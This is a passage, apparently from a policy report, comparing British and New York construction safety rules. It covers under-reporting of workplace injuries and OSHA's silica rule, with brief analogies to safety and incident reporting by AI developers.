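Injury surveys offer better support. Wustemann reports that the rate of self-reported construction injuries fell by almost a fifth, from 3,080 per 100,000 workers in 2015 to 2,500 in 2025, while the government was cutting resources for inspection. There was no corresponding fall across the whole economy, which helps to rule out explanations that would apply to all workers, such as a change in how people answer surveys. But other changes within construction, such as better lifting equipment or more factory-made parts, could still explain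 the fall, and Wustemann calls CDM's share of the credit "debatable". HSE adds that the latest injury rate, an average over three years, is not statistically different from the rate for 2016/17 to 2018/19, so much of the fall may have come soon after 2015 or may be survey noise. British builders had also needed written plans since 1995, so the figures after 2015 can at most test a revision of the rules.

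HSE has evaluated each version of the regulations, mainly by asking the people who work under them. A survey conducted before the 2007 revision, reported in HSE's *Construction (Design and Management) Regulations 2007*, estimated that complying with the original rules cost no more than 2% of a project's value. HSE's *Evaluation of the Construction (Design and Management) Regulations 2007* found that design, management and site practices improved between 2006 and 2010, and that respondents rated the benefits of the new rules above their costs.

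Property clients came to the opposite view. *Construction clients slam CDM safety regs* (Prior, 2010) reports on a study by the researchers Pye Tait for two clients' organisations. Clients complained that the 2007 rules had raised costs without improving safety, and two thirds of companies did not know about the legislation. Clients had an interest in lighter duties, just as safety professionals have an interest in keeping the existing ones. A survey of either group can show whether people like a rule and know what it requires, but injury counts are a better measure of whether the rule improves safety.

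The directive should allow a stronger test, because it bound every member state and they put it into national law on different dates. But researchers who compare accident rates before and after it have to account for differences in how countries record accidents and for rates that were already falling. Cochrane's review of construction regulations was inconclusive, and the British record does not resolve the question. An international comparison that HSE published in 2026, summarised by Clark, found that Britain's rate of workplace deaths was similar to those of several EU countries and of Switzerland, which has never been in the EU. That comparison covers all industries, so it is only weak evidence that countries can reach a low death rate without the directive.

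### New York's falling injuries and its two death counts

The New York City Department of Buildings publishes its own count of incidents, injuries and deaths. It defines an incident as any event on a building site that causes or could have caused injury or significant damage, including near misses. It counts an injury when a worker leaves the site for medical attention. The federal figures for 2015 and 2020 to 2024 come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics or from newspapers and campaigners who used federal data.

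| Year | Incidents (city) | Injuries (city) | Deaths (city) | Deaths (federal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1,011 | 472 | 12 | 17 |
| 2017 | 1,212 | 671 | 12 | – |
| 2018 | 1,193 | 759 | 13 | – |
| 2020 | 796 | 502 | 8 | 13 |
| 2021 | 712 | 505 | 9 | 20 |
| 2022 | 752 | 554 | 11 | 24 |
| 2023 | 841 | 692 | 7 | 24 or 30 |
| 2024 | 638 | 482 | 7 | 19 or 20 |
| 2025 | 432 | 320 | 10 | – |

Reported injuries peaked in 2018, the year after the city passed its training law, and had fallen 58% by 2025. The Department credits training, better supervision by contractors, and more inspections that it initiated itself, which grew from 5% of its annual workload to over 30%. These all changed within a few years of one another, so it is impossible to tell from the totals what effect the 40-hour card had by itself.

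Injury counts also depend on how much building work is done. There were 3.4 injuries per thousand permits issued in 2020, 4.3 in 2023, 3.0 in 2024 and 2.1 in 2025. Permits are a crude measure of building work, since one may cover a bathroom or a skyscraper, but the injury rate per permit improved only modestly until 2025. That year, injuries fell by a third and deaths rose from seven to ten.

That combination is one reason to wonder whether contractors have become less willing to report incidents. Another is that incidents in which nobody was hurt have fallen much faster than injuries. Subtracting injuries from incidents leaves about 540 such events in 2017 and about 110 in 2025, a fall of roughly 80%, while injuries fell by only about half. (The subtraction is approximate, because one incident can injure several people.) Safer sites should have fewer accidents of both kinds, but it is not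 obvious why the harmless ones should fall so much faster unless contractors have stopped reporting them. The Department has also updated its methods, which may explain part of the change.

Contractors sometimes fail to report even deaths. The Department learned of one of the ten deaths in 2025 only after OSHA received an anonymous tip. The worker had suffered severe burns while welding in a restaurant being renovated without a permit. In another case, a worker fell from a scaffold on July 19, and the Department's inspectors did not visit until September 11 because nobody had notified them.

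Federal statisticians count many more construction deaths than the city does. For 2023 the city counted seven, while the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Fatal Work Injuries in New York City* (2025) gives 24 in the construction industry and 30 among people in construction and extraction occupations, some of whom worked for employers in other industries. ENR's *Are New York Construction Workers Safer?* describes the dispute over these counts. The New York Committee for Occupational Safety and Health (NYCOSH), a campaigning group with union members, used the figure of 30 and argued that construction was getting deadlier. An association of non-union contractors preferred the city's figure and accused NYCOSH of padding its total with deaths unrelated to building, such as those of window washers.

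Much of the difference comes from what each count includes. In *NYC Construction Fatalities (OSHA)*, the Department explains that its jurisdiction excludes road and transit projects and medical emergencies. The federal census also includes drug overdoses at work, which caused 16 of the city's 69 workplace deaths across all industries in 2023. These exclusions may not explain the whole gap. In the federal count, falls, slips and trips killed 12 construction workers, more than the Department's total for all causes combined. Only two of the 24 construction deaths in the federal count were at firms classed as heavy and civil engineering, the group that builds roads.

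The city previously used an even narrower rule, counting only deaths that involved a breach of its construction code, according to The Real Deal's *City excludes more than one-third of construction worker deaths in official count* (2016). The city's count left out a boom operator crushed by a crane arm and a man who fell down an elevator shaft. The Department's 2025 report still gives 12 deaths for 2015, so its earliest figures may follow that rule.

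The federal data can also mislead. In *Deadly Skyline*, NYCOSH's annual report, Fisher and Obernauer (2026) report that construction deaths in the city fell from 30 in 2023 to 19 in 2024. Khafagy (2026), in *Construction Work Remains the Deadliest Job in New York City*, gives 20 for 2024. A drop from 30 to 19 is 37%, but the fatality rate in *Deadly Skyline* fell by only 19%, from 11.6 to 9.4 per 100,000 workers, which is close to what a drop from 24 to 19 would produce. The 30 is a count by occupation, and the 19 is probably a count by industry. If so, the real improvement was about half as large as it looks.

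Construction deaths in New York have fallen since the training law by the city's count but not by the federal one. The city counted 36 worker deaths in 2015–2017 and 24 in 2023–2025, though a difference that large would arise by chance about 15% of the time if the risk had not changed. Fisher and Obernauer's federal figures average 21 deaths a year from 2015 to 2020 and 23 from 2021 to 2024, or 22 if the lower figure is used for 2023. The city's count is closer to what a site safety plan might prevent, because the federal count includes overdoses, which fences and nets can't stop. But the city relies on contractors to report deaths, and the federal census does not.

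At least five of the ten workers who died in 2025 were probably on sites that had no approved plan. Four were at buildings of six storeys or fewer, and the fifth was the welder in the restaurant. The Department's approval process cannot affect a contractor who never applies for a permit. Another of the ten died at the site of a 43-storey tower, when a rope slipped along a 40-foot steel tube that an excavator was lifting and the tube struck the worker in the face. Drawings of fences and netting are unlikely to have prevented that death.

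### When the plan becomes paperwork

British critics have complained for over twenty years that builders write safety plans to satisfy the rules and then forget them. In 2003, eight years after the first regulations took effect, researchers working for HSE found that people in the industry treated safety plans and risk assessments as "a paper exercise" (O'Reilly, *Pre-2007 research by the HSE into construction accidents*). The researchers also found that clients and designers gave too little thought to safety despite their legal duties.

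The 2007 revision was partly an answer to this. HSENI, the Northern Irish regulator, says the revision was meant, among other things, to simplify the rules, give the client a new adviser called the CDM co-ordinator, and "bear down on bureaucracy". The pilot study for HSE's *Evaluation of Construction (Design and Management) Regulations 2007* found three of the objectives met and two partly met, but some respondents doubted that the rules had cut bureaucracy or improved communication within project teams. HSE's draft evaluation of October 2010 found that the rules were generally an improvement on those of 1994 but that bureaucracy was still a concern.

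The government tried again in 2015, abolishing the CDM co-ordinator and dividing the job between the principal contractor and a new principal designer, who was supposed to deal with hazards during the design stage. HSE also meant to require fewer forms and less duplication, according to the Chartered Institute of Building, which was surveying the industry on whether the rules work (CIOB, 2026). The new regulations require anyone who provides safety information to make it comprehensible.

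HSE's second review of the 2015 regulations, published in 2026, concluded that they remain "fit for purpose" (Construction Management, *CDM 2015 ‘remains fit for purpose’, concludes HSE review*). According to Gooding's *CDM a decade on*, the review credits the regulations with better coordination of safety across the industry. But people in the industry still complained of copied text, bloated files and risk information irrelevant to the project. Clients often appointed the principal designer just before building began, too late to change the design, and some chose cheap providers who had taken only a brief course. So there is some evidence that coordination improved, but very little that either reform got rid of useless paperwork.

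The problem persists because a contractor whose client checks only that a plan exists can reuse the last one and change the address. Writing a good plan takes an experienced manager several days, and nobody hears about the accident it prevents. An AI developer would face the same temptation if the law required it to write a safety document but gave no official the power to reject it.

One remedy is to stop accepting the plan as a legal defence. In *CDM 2015 review*, the construction lawyer Evans sees regulators and courts moving away from accepting procedural compliance and towards asking whether the people responsible actually controlled the risk. A demanding client can also help. Imperial College London's *Construction Phase Plan* guidance, for example, tells contractors to write for the particular project and leave out generic risk assessments that obscure the important arrangements.

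New York's remedy is an official who can refuse permission, and this sometimes works very well. In May 2025, examiners reviewing plans for the Brooklyn Mirage, a music venue, noticed signs of serious hazards. An audit then found that the builders had not followed the design for the steel truss over the stage, and that nobody had engineered the structure to withstand wind. The venue did not open in that condition. The case shows that a competent reader can find a danger in plans before it hurts anyone, although these were building plans rather than a site safety plan.

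Many dangers on a building site never appear in a written plan. In January 2025 a worker in Brooklyn fell about 70 feet while taking down a scaffold, and survived. He had a harness and an independent lifeline, but had tied himself to the scaffold instead of the lifeline. Nobody had given him the required safety orientation. A plan examiner could not have foreseen this, but a site safety manager on site might have.

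Researchers could use the lower threshold of December 2024 to measure the combined effect of the plan and the manager. According to Smart Cities Dive, the change brought thousands of additional projects under the rules. Buildings of seven to nine storeys now need both, while those of ten or more already did. If injuries per worker fall faster in the first group than in the second, the requirement is probably the cause. Researchers would need hospital or compensation records, because a site safety manager may report injuries that a smaller contractor would have concealed.

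## Accident reporting by employers, and how much goes unreported

British and American law both require employers to report serious accidents at work, but regulators in both countries estimate that employers report only about half of the serious injuries they should. Inspectors still use the reports to find dangerous workplaces. But a company that reports few injuries may just be hiding more. In American construction, the states with the lowest reported injury rates tend to have the highest death rates.

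### What employers must report

RIDDOR puts the duty to report on a "responsible person", usually the employer. According to *RIDDOR*, a guide by the law firm rradar, if a self-employed plasterer breaks a leg on someone else's site, whoever controls the site must report it once someone has told them about it. Workers and their families can raise a concern with HSE, but only the responsible person can make a RIDDOR report.

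In the United States, the duty to report an injury falls on the employer who supervises the worker day to day, even if a staffing agency pays the wages. Nobody has to report a self-employed builder's injury, because federal safety law covers only employees.

| Event | Great Britain (RIDDOR) | United States (OSHA) |
|---|---|---|
| Death | Any death within a year of a work accident, including a passer-by's; report within 10 days | A worker's death within 30 days of the accident; report within 8 hours |
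| Serious injury | Injuries on a fixed list, such as most fractures, amputations and serious burns; within 10 days | Admission to hospital, amputation or loss of an eye; within 24 hours |
| Long absence | More than 7 days off work or unable to do normal duties; within 15 days | No report |
| Disease | Six listed diseases, plus cancers and infections linked to work; after diagnosis | Only if the worker dies or enters hospital |
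| Near miss | Listed "dangerous occurrences", such as the failure of lifting equipment; within 10 days | No report |

The British list comes from HSE's *Types of reportable incidents*. The 10-day limit comes from North East Lincolnshire Council's *Accidents and incidents*, which adds that the responsible person must first notify the authority by the quickest practicable means. The American deadlines are in *Year One of OSHA's Severe Injury Reporting Program* (Michaels, 2016).

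The two thresholds cover different accidents. A British contractor must report a worker's broken arm even if the hospital sends the worker home the same day, but an American contractor need not. An American contractor must tell OSHA about a back injury that keeps a worker in hospital for one night, but a British contractor need not tell HSE if the worker returns to normal duties within the week.

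Less serious injuries go into the employer's own records. A British employer must record any injury that keeps someone from normal work for more than three days. Most American employers with more than ten workers must keep a log of injuries that need more than first aid, and many must send OSHA a yearly summary. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, estimated that employers had to send OSHA 2016 summaries for 451,000 workplaces and sent them for 159,000, or 35%.

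### How much is missing

HSE learns of almost every reportable workplace death but only about half of reportable non-fatal injuries to employees, according to its *Data Sources* (2025). HSE estimates the injury figure by comparing employers' reports with the Labour Force Survey, in which interviewers ask people in a sample of households whether they have been hurt at work.

The raw totals are much further apart. The survey estimated that 688,000 workers were injured in the year to March 2026, while employers reported 58,298 injuries (Ingham 2026, *Workplace injuries and ill health cost Great Britain £24.6bn a year*). Most of that difference arises because the survey includes the self-employed and counts injuries too minor to report, not because employers under-report.

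The gap looks wider in construction. HSE estimates that 50,000 construction workers a year were injured in the three years to March 2025, and that 29% of the injuries led to more than seven days off work. That makes about 14,500 reportable injuries a year. Employers reported 3,726 in 2024/25, about a quarter of that number.

Those reports cover employees only, so the comparison is partly unfair to employers. If a third of the injured workers were self-employed, employers would have reported about 39% of the serious injuries to their own staff. The true share may be lower, because the 14,500 figure leaves out broken bones and other listed injuries that kept people off work for a week or less. The survey reaches only about 31,000 households, so its construction figures are probably based on a few dozen injured people a year. HSE gives no percentage for construction but warns that under-reporting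 is especially bad for the self-employed.

Until 2015 OSHA knew even less, because employers had to report a non-fatal accident only if it put at least three workers in hospital. In the first year under the new rule, they reported 10,388 severe injuries. Construction firms filed 19% of the reports of hospital admissions and 10% of the reports of amputations, or about 1,700 in all. Michaels, who ran OSHA at the time, estimated that employers had failed to report "perhaps 50% or more" of severe injuries. He based this partly on the number of injury claims made to state workers' compensation schemes.

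In *OSHA Needs to Improve the Guidance for Its Fatality and Severe Injury Reporting Program* (2018), the Labor Department's Inspector General criticised OSHA for doing too little about unreported injuries. OSHA had given its offices no formal guidance on finding them, and some officials said they could only rely on what employers told them. The auditors also examined 21 deaths and injuries that employers reported between 2 and 47 days after the accident. OSHA should have imposed a penalty in 17 of these cases but did not.

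The audit repeats Michaels's estimate of 50% without measuring the gap itself, but it describes a more direct test from Massachusetts. State health officials used compensation records to identify 120 of the most serious work-related amputations, and employers had reported only 38 of them (32%) to OSHA. An amputation is hard to mistake for a minor injury, so doubts about severity cannot explain this result. The result may not apply to builders, however, because factories file most of the amputation reports that OSHA receives. Two other states that checked compensation records gave the Inspector General lower estimates of the unreported share, one below 25% and the other about 50%.

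OSHA also found violations in employers' own logs at close to half of the workplaces whose injury records it inspected between 2009 and 2012.

### Why people keep quiet

Some employers do not know the rules. Large companies filed most of the American reports in 2015, and Michaels thought that many smaller ones had never heard of the new duty. Many British employers evidently find it hard to tell whether an accident is reportable. According to HSE's *Consultation on proposals for The Reporting of Injuries, Diseases and Dangerous Occurrences* (2026), 7,742 of the RIDDOR reports for 2024/25, or 8.2%, described events that nobody had to report.

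The risk of an inspection probably deters employers from reporting more than the paperwork does. HSE estimates that a RIDDOR form takes 23.5 minutes and costs a business about £12. OSHA sent an inspector in response to about a third of the 2015 reports, and an inspector who comes about one accident can issue citations for other hazards. An employer who didn't report risked a modest fine. OSHA issued 1,865 citations for late reporting between January 2015 and April 2017, and the initial penalties averaged about $2,800.

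Michaels describes a builder whose temporary worker asked for fall protection, did not get it, and fell through a roof, breaking several bones. The builder waited three days to report the accident. In that time he bought the missing equipment and coached other workers to claim that they had always had it and that the victim had chosen not to wear it.

Contractors also have commercial reasons to underreport injuries. Clients often ask bidders for their recorded injury rates, so an honest contractor can lose work to one that records fewer of its injuries. Insurance premiums give larger firms a reason to hide injuries as well as prevent them, and managers may earn bonuses for a good safety record. According to Michaels, some employers have offered workers prizes for not reporting injuries.

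Workers also have reasons not to report injuries. In OSHA's review of injury records, employees' answers pointed to fear of reprisal and employers' disciplinary programmes as the most important causes of missing entries. Subcontracting probably makes this worse, because a self-employed bricklayer who tells the main contractor about an injury risks not being hired again.

### Low injury rates and high death rates

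If some employers hide many more injuries than others, reported injury rates could rank them in the wrong order. Researchers can check this in construction because the Bureau of Labor Statistics counts deaths without relying on employers to report them.

American states with low reported rates of non-fatal injury tend to have high fatality rates, and vice versa, according to Mendeloff and Burns's *States with low non-fatal injury rates have high fatality rates and vice-versa* (2013). According to RAND's *States with Low Workplace Nonfatal Injury Rates Have High Fatality Rates* (2012), the states with few reported injuries and many deaths were mostly in the South and had lower wages, weaker unions and lower compensation benefits. States with the opposite pattern were mostly in the West and carried out more inspections.

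Mendeloff and Gray (2020), in *Measuring Workplace Risks across States*, repeated the comparison for 24 states from 1996 to 2014. They used injury rates from the Bureau's survey of employers, counting only injuries that led to time off, restricted duties or a transfer. They excluded deaths from violence and deaths from most transport accidents. States with higher injury rates tended to have lower death rates (the correlation was −0.37). Construction employers in Georgia reported injuries at half the rate of those in Wisconsin, but the death rate in Georgia was 2.5 times as high.

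With only 24 states, a correlation of this size is not conclusive. If the two rates were unrelated, chance would produce one at least as strong, in either direction, about 7% of the time. But the data do not show the clearly positive correlation that anyone using reported injuries to measure danger would need.

Mendeloff and Gray considered whether different kinds of building work could explain the negative correlation, since heavy construction is deadlier than other kinds. But when they repeated the analysis for specialty trade contractors alone, the correlation was even more negative. They also considered whether fatal and non-fatal accidents have different causes. They argued that this could explain a correlation near zero but not a negative one.

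Their explanation is that employers who suppress injury reports also tend to do less to prevent accidents. Compensation rules also seem to contribute to underreporting. In states where an injured worker must wait seven days for benefits, reported injury rates are 30% to 40% lower than in states with a three-day wait. A worker who cannot afford a week without pay may come to work hurt, so the employer logs no absence. The employer then pays fewer claims, and people at the company learn less about what is going wrong.

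Under-reporting probably does not account for the whole pattern. If Georgia had as many injuries per death as Wisconsin, its employers would have to be recording only a fifth as large a share of them as Wisconsin's employers do. Low wages and weak unions could also both raise deaths and discourage reporting, without the missing reports causing any deaths. A comparison of states cannot show that the contractors who hide injuries are the ones whose workers die, but it does show that a low reported injury rate is not evidence that sites are safe.

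This mistake has affected a debate in Congress. In 1999, opponents of a bill requiring employers to set up safety programmes pointed out that California, Washington and Oregon already required them and had more lost-workday injuries than the national average. But all three states had death rates well below the average.

### When more reports are good news

The number of reports depends on two things that can move in opposite directions:

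$$\text{reports} = \text{reportable events} \times \text{share of them reported}$$

Suppose a contractor has 100 reportable injuries in a year and reports 50 of them to the authorities. The next year a new safety manager cuts injuries to 80 and makes sure 60 are reported. Reports have risen by 20% even though injuries have fallen by 20%, so a client who looked only at the reports would think the sites had become more dangerous.

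Changes to reporting rules and systems can also reduce the number of injuries reported. In April 2012 the British government raised the reporting threshold from absences of more than three days to absences of more than seven, so employers no longer had to report many injuries that were as common as before. HSE's *Data sources* lists this among the changes that affect its statistics. In May 2022 HSE withdrew a feature that let companies' own software file reports automatically. About 10% of injury reports had arrived that way, and some of those companies may not have gone back to filling in forms.

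In Britain, employers' injury reports fell from 61,663 in 2023/24 to 59,219 in 2024/25, while the survey estimate of injured workers rose from 604,000 to 680,000, according to WorkNest (2025), a consultancy. Over the two years to 2025/26, for which Ingham gives the latest figures, reports fell by 5% and the survey estimate rose by 14%. Sampling error may explain much of the rise, and HSE considered the injury rates up to 2024/25 similar to the rate before the pandemic, but the survey gives no evidence that injuries fell as reports did.

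Likewise, a regulator that treated a rise in incident reports from AI developers as a sign of danger would penalise the companies that looked hardest for incidents.

### What regulators do with the reports

RIDDOR reports can be useful even though employers don't report every injury, because each one gives inspectors the address of a workplace. The household survey gives HSE a better estimate of how many people get hurt, but HSE cannot use it to choose sites for inspection because respondents are promised confidentiality.

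HSE sorts RIDDOR reports by risk and passes them to the authority responsible for the workplace, which may send an inspector. OSHA more often asks the employer to investigate, explain the causes and propose repairs, as it did for 62% of the 2015 reports. This costs far less than an inspection, but it relies on the employer for the investigation as well as the report. The Inspector General estimated that in 87% of these cases OSHA either recorded no justification for leaving the investigation to the employer or closed the case without enough evidence that the employer had fixed the hazard.

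Reports can also reveal a pattern that no single employer would notice. Soon after the 2015 rule began, OSHA's Atlanta office saw that supermarket and restaurant workers kept losing fingertips to food slicers, and its staff sent safety advice to more than 3,000 locations. They didn't need a full count of slicer injuries, because a cluster of reports was enough to show the hazard.

Both regulators publish totals from the reports, broken down by industry. Michaels was confident that the American programme had prevented many thousands of injuries, and he gives good examples of employers who installed guards or redesigned machines. But he does not compare them with similar employers who had no duty to report, and some of them might have made these changes anyway after a worker was maimed. His evidence is therefore much weaker than the evidence from studies of inspections.

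Reports are less helpful for deciding what the law should cover, because they contain only what the law already requires. HSE describes a tunnelling project in Britain where water burst into a small chamber while people were working there in compressed air. They had to escape by emergency decompression, which is itself dangerous. The contractor did not have to report this, because the list of dangerous occurrences does not cover tunnels.

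### The 2026 consultation on RIDDOR

HSE proposed adding tunnels to the list in a consultation that ran from April 7 to July 7, 2026. It had not published a response by late August. In November, the latest main changes to the reporting rules that HSE listed were still those of 2013.

HSE makes five proposals in the consultation. It would clarify terms such as "injury" and "enclosed space", lengthen the list of reportable diseases from six to 19, let nurses and physiotherapists as well as doctors diagnose them, extend the list of dangerous occurrences, and simplify the online form.

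The changes to dangerous occurrences would affect construction most. Builders would have to report objects that fall from a structure and could have killed or seriously injured someone, which HSE expects to produce about 450 reports a year. A clearer rule on structural collapse, covering trenches and temporary works, would add about 250, and reporting overturned excavators and similar machines would add about 75. Builders would also have to report whipping hoses on concrete pumps, which have killed people.

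Diving contractors currently have to report some events only if they cause a "significant risk of personal injury". HSE wants to delete that phrase because companies often use it to avoid reporting. Yet it proposes a similar condition for falling objects, since without one builders would have to report every dropped bolt. A condition that depends on judgement leaves the decision to the company, which has a reason to stay silent. Drafters of reporting thresholds for AI face the same choice between relying on the company's judgement and requiring reports of trivial events.

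By HSE's estimates, reporting the new diseases, diagnoses and dangerous occurrences would cost businesses and regulators about £500,000 in total over ten years. But it expects businesses to spend about £46 million reading up on the changes.

HSE hopes that clearer definitions and a shorter form will reduce both unnecessary reports and failures to report. In its questionnaire, it asks what might prevent someone from reporting and lists five possible reasons. Four concern confusion, effort or delay, and one concerns blame and legal action, but none mentions losing a contract. None of HSE's five proposals would introduce checks of employers' reports against hospital records or raise the penalty for failing to report, so they would do little about a contractor who understands the rules and chooses not to report.

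## Silica and asbestos: slow harm from the same building sites

Dust from building work also kills people, usually decades after they breathe it in. The employers and regulators are the same as for falls and trench collapses, but there is no accident to report, and the worker may have retired long before falling ill. Regulators who want to prevent these deaths have to control the dust before they can count the deaths it causes. In the United States, OSHA took 45 years to tighten its first limit on silica.

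Silica is a mineral found in sand, stone, brick and concrete. Cutting or drilling these materials releases particles that can be 100 times smaller than ordinary grains of sand, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Respirable Crystalline Silica in the Workplace* (2017). The particles reach deep into the lungs and cause lung cancer and silicosis, an incurable scarring that makes breathing progressively harder. Silicosis usually takes ten years or more to appear, but very heavy exposure can kill much sooner. In the early 1930s, hundreds of men died after digging the Hawk's Nest Tunnel in West Virginia. The exact number is unknown, but a congressional resolution of 1936 put it at 476, and a study published in 1986 estimated more than 700.

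Asbestos is a fibrous mineral that builders used for insulation and fire protection. People who inhale the fibres can develop mesothelioma, a cancer that usually affects the lining of the lungs. Illness typically begins at least 30 years after first exposure, according to HSE's *Mesothelioma statistics for Great Britain, 2026* (2026), and patients often die within a year of their first symptoms. Asbestos also causes lung cancer and asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs.

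A doctor who diagnoses mesothelioma can be fairly sure that asbestos caused it, but not where the patient breathed it in. A carpenter who started work in 1965 may have sawn insulation board for dozens of contractors, many of which no longer exist. British statisticians code only the last occupation on a death certificate, so a carpenter who ended his career as a caretaker is recorded as a caretaker. They code occupation only for people who die before 75, and more than 70% of mesothelioma deaths now come after that age. Britain's state benefit for industrial diseases avoids part of the problem by paying claimants without asking which employer was at fault.

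When a worker develops lung cancer, even the substance that caused it is uncertain, because smoking causes the same disease. Researchers can estimate how many lung cancers asbestos caused in a large group of workers, but they can't tell which patients would have stayed healthy without it.

### Disease deaths and accident deaths

| | Deaths in a year | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Great Britain, construction accidents, 2025/26 | 25 | Count |
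| Great Britain, mesothelioma from all past exposures, 2024 | 2,146 | Count |
| Great Britain, cancer caused by past construction work, 2005 | about 3,500 | Estimate |
| United States, construction injuries, 2024 | 1,034 | Count |
| United States, deaths the 2016 silica rule should prevent, all industries | 642 | Forecast |

The estimate of 3,500 comes from a 2012 study, used in HSE's construction statistics, that attributed about 8,000 British cancer deaths in 2005 to people's jobs. Past construction work accounted for about 3,500 of them, and asbestos had caused around 70% of those. HSE's *Latest annual work-related fatalities published* (2026) reports that accidents in all British industries killed 217 workers in 2005/06, about a sixteenth of the number killed by cancer from past construction work.

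This comparison is somewhat unfair to the builders of 2005, because most of the cancers came from dust that workers had breathed decades earlier, when accidents were also more common. But the 3,500 cancer deaths are still seven times the 495 deaths from accidents across all industries in 1981. Each accidental death probably took away more years of life, since most people who die of mesothelioma are over 75.

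The 2,146 mesothelioma deaths in 2024 include people who breathed asbestos in shipyards, schools and homes. An earlier British study found that only about a third of cases in women came from their own work or from living with someone who worked with asbestos. For men born in the 1940s, another study attributed about 46% of cases to building work, and 17% to carpentry alone. If the 46% applied to all 1,771 men who died in 2024, building work caused about 800 of their deaths. This rough figure is more than thirty times the number of construction workers killed in accidents in 2025/26, and it excludes lung cancer. HSE's *Asbestos-related disease statistics in Great Britain, 2026* (2026) estimates that asbestos causes about as many deaths from lung cancer as from mesothelioma, and around 5,000 deaths a year in all.

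American figures are much less complete. The federal census's 1,034 deaths exclude masons who die of silicosis, because the census counts a fatal illness only if an injury triggered it. For silica, the best-known figure is OSHA's forecast that its 2016 rule will eventually prevent 642 deaths a year. The Congressional Research Service divides these into 325 from silicosis and other non-cancerous lung diseases, 193 from kidney disease and 124 from lung cancer. The forecast covers all industries, but about two million of the 2.3 million workers exposed to silica are in construction, according to OSHA's *US Labor Department announces final rule to improve U.S. workers' protection* (2016). It leaves out people who will die from silica exposure even under the new rule, so the total number of deaths must be higher.

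### From the 1971 limit to the 2016 rule

OSHA set its first silica limits in 1971. They allowed about 250 micrograms per cubic metre of air in construction and 100 in most other industries, according to *North America's Building Trades Unions v. Occupational Safety & Health Administration* (2017), in which the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, reviewed the rule that replaced them.

The Congressional Research Service traces these limits to a 1929 government study of granite cutters in Barre, Vermont. The study recommended a level of dust that affordable ventilation could achieve, but according to a later review, that level had not been found to prevent silicosis. By the 1930s, Vermont's granite cutters had bargained for ventilation in their sheds, according to Silica-Safe's *Rulemaking history and timeline*, and Labor Secretary Frances Perkins was urging the rest of industry to use existing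 methods of reducing dust.

In 1974 the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, a federal research body, recommended a limit of 50 micrograms, half the limit for general industry and a fifth of the limit for construction. OSHA asked for comments but did not adopt it. In 1992 OSHA proposed cutting the main construction limit to 100 micrograms as part of a revision covering many substances. An appeals court then struck down an earlier part of the revision because OSHA had not justified the new limit for each substance separately. The ruling also ended the construction proposal.

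Meanwhile, builders had begun to use power tools that cut concrete and masonry dry, often in a cloud of dust. In 1996 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified silica as a known human carcinogen, and the following year OSHA put a new silica rule on its agenda. OSHA sent a draft to the White House in February 2011 for a review that was supposed to take at most 120 days but took two and a half years.

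OSHA issued the rule in March 2016, with a limit of 50 micrograms for construction and the other industries it covered. The Labor Secretary said it had taken more than 40 years "for the politics to catch up with the science", according to Safety+Health's *OSHA releases long-awaited final rule on silica*. Builders had until June 2017 to comply, and OSHA began enforcing the rule on construction sites that September.

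In December 2017 the D.C. Circuit rejected all the industry's objections to OSHA's silica rule. The unions won on one point. They wanted protection for workers whose doctors advise them to stop working in silica dust, and the court told OSHA to reconsider because it had not adequately explained why the rule offered none. More than eight years later, J. J. Keller's *OSHA publishes long-awaited Regulatory Agenda* (2026) still lists this protection among OSHA's "long-term actions", along with possible changes to the controls for construction. The rule remains in force. In May 2026 OSHA applied to renew the rule's monitoring and medical record requirements without changing them, according to OSHA's *Information Collection Request* (2026).

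### Why it took so long

OSHA once issued rules much faster. The union official Seminario told the Senate that in its first decade the agency produced rules on asbestos, lead and other hazards in one to three years each. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) reports an average of more than seven years from 1981 to 2010. Officials and experts gave GAO several reasons, including extra procedures, changing priorities and demanding court reviews.

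The courts demanded more of OSHA after a 1980 Supreme Court case about benzene. Before OSHA can set a limit on a substance, it must show that long-term exposure at current levels more likely than not poses a "significant risk" to workers, and that the limit would reduce it. The justices suggested that a one-in-a-thousand chance of death could count as significant and that one in a billion probably would not. OSHA can identify workers who died in falls from roofs, but for silica it had to estimate the probability of harm and defend every step of the calculation.

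The death count helped the rule's opponents. Death certificates mentioning silicosis fell by nearly 90% between 1968 and 2010, and the American Chemistry Council, an industry group, argued from this that the 1971 limits worked and needed only better enforcement. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which compiles the figures, had two other explanations. Many people who died in the early years had breathed the dust before 1971, and fewer Americans now worked in heavy industries such as mining. The agency's explanations seem more convincing for the early part of the fall, since silicosis takes so long to develop, but it's impossible to tell from the totals how much the old limits contributed.

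Business groups also pointed out that in an early version of its forecast, OSHA expected the rule to prevent 162 deaths a year from silicosis and similar lung diseases, more than all the silicosis deaths recorded in 2010. OSHA replied that its figure included other diseases, such as chronic bronchitis and emphysema. That answers the objection, but it also means that much of the expected benefit comes from preventing deaths that nobody will be able to identify as silica deaths, before or after the rule.

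The two sides disagreed just as much about cost. A coalition of construction trade associations estimated $4.9 billion a year for the proposed rule, and OSHA estimated about $1 billion for the final one. OSHA valued the lives saved and illnesses avoided at $8.7 billion a year, well above even the builders' figure, so the case for the rule depended more on the estimate of deaths than on the price of equipment.

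### The evidence that persuaded the court

OSHA based that estimate on studies of workers whose exposure to silica researchers could reconstruct over many years. These studies measured the total dose:

$$\text{cumulative exposure} = \text{average concentration} \times \text{years of exposure}$$

By this measure, nine years at the old construction limit of 250 micrograms equal 45 years at the new limit of 50. OSHA then calculated how many extra deaths from silicosis and other non-cancerous lung diseases to expect among people exposed for a working life of 45 years. The result was 85 deaths per 1,000 people at 100 micrograms and 44 at 50 micrograms.

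At the 2024 rate of 9.2 deaths per 100,000 full-time workers, about 4 in every 1,000 construction workers would die of an injury over 45 years. Someone who spent those 45 years at the new silica limit would be about ten times as likely to die from the dust as from an accident. Few builders breathe that much dust every day for 45 years, so the average builder's risk is a good deal lower. But the new limit is clearly not safe, since a risk of 44 in 1,000 is far above the Supreme Court's benchmark of one in 1,000. The law requires OSHA to protect workers only as far as is feasible.

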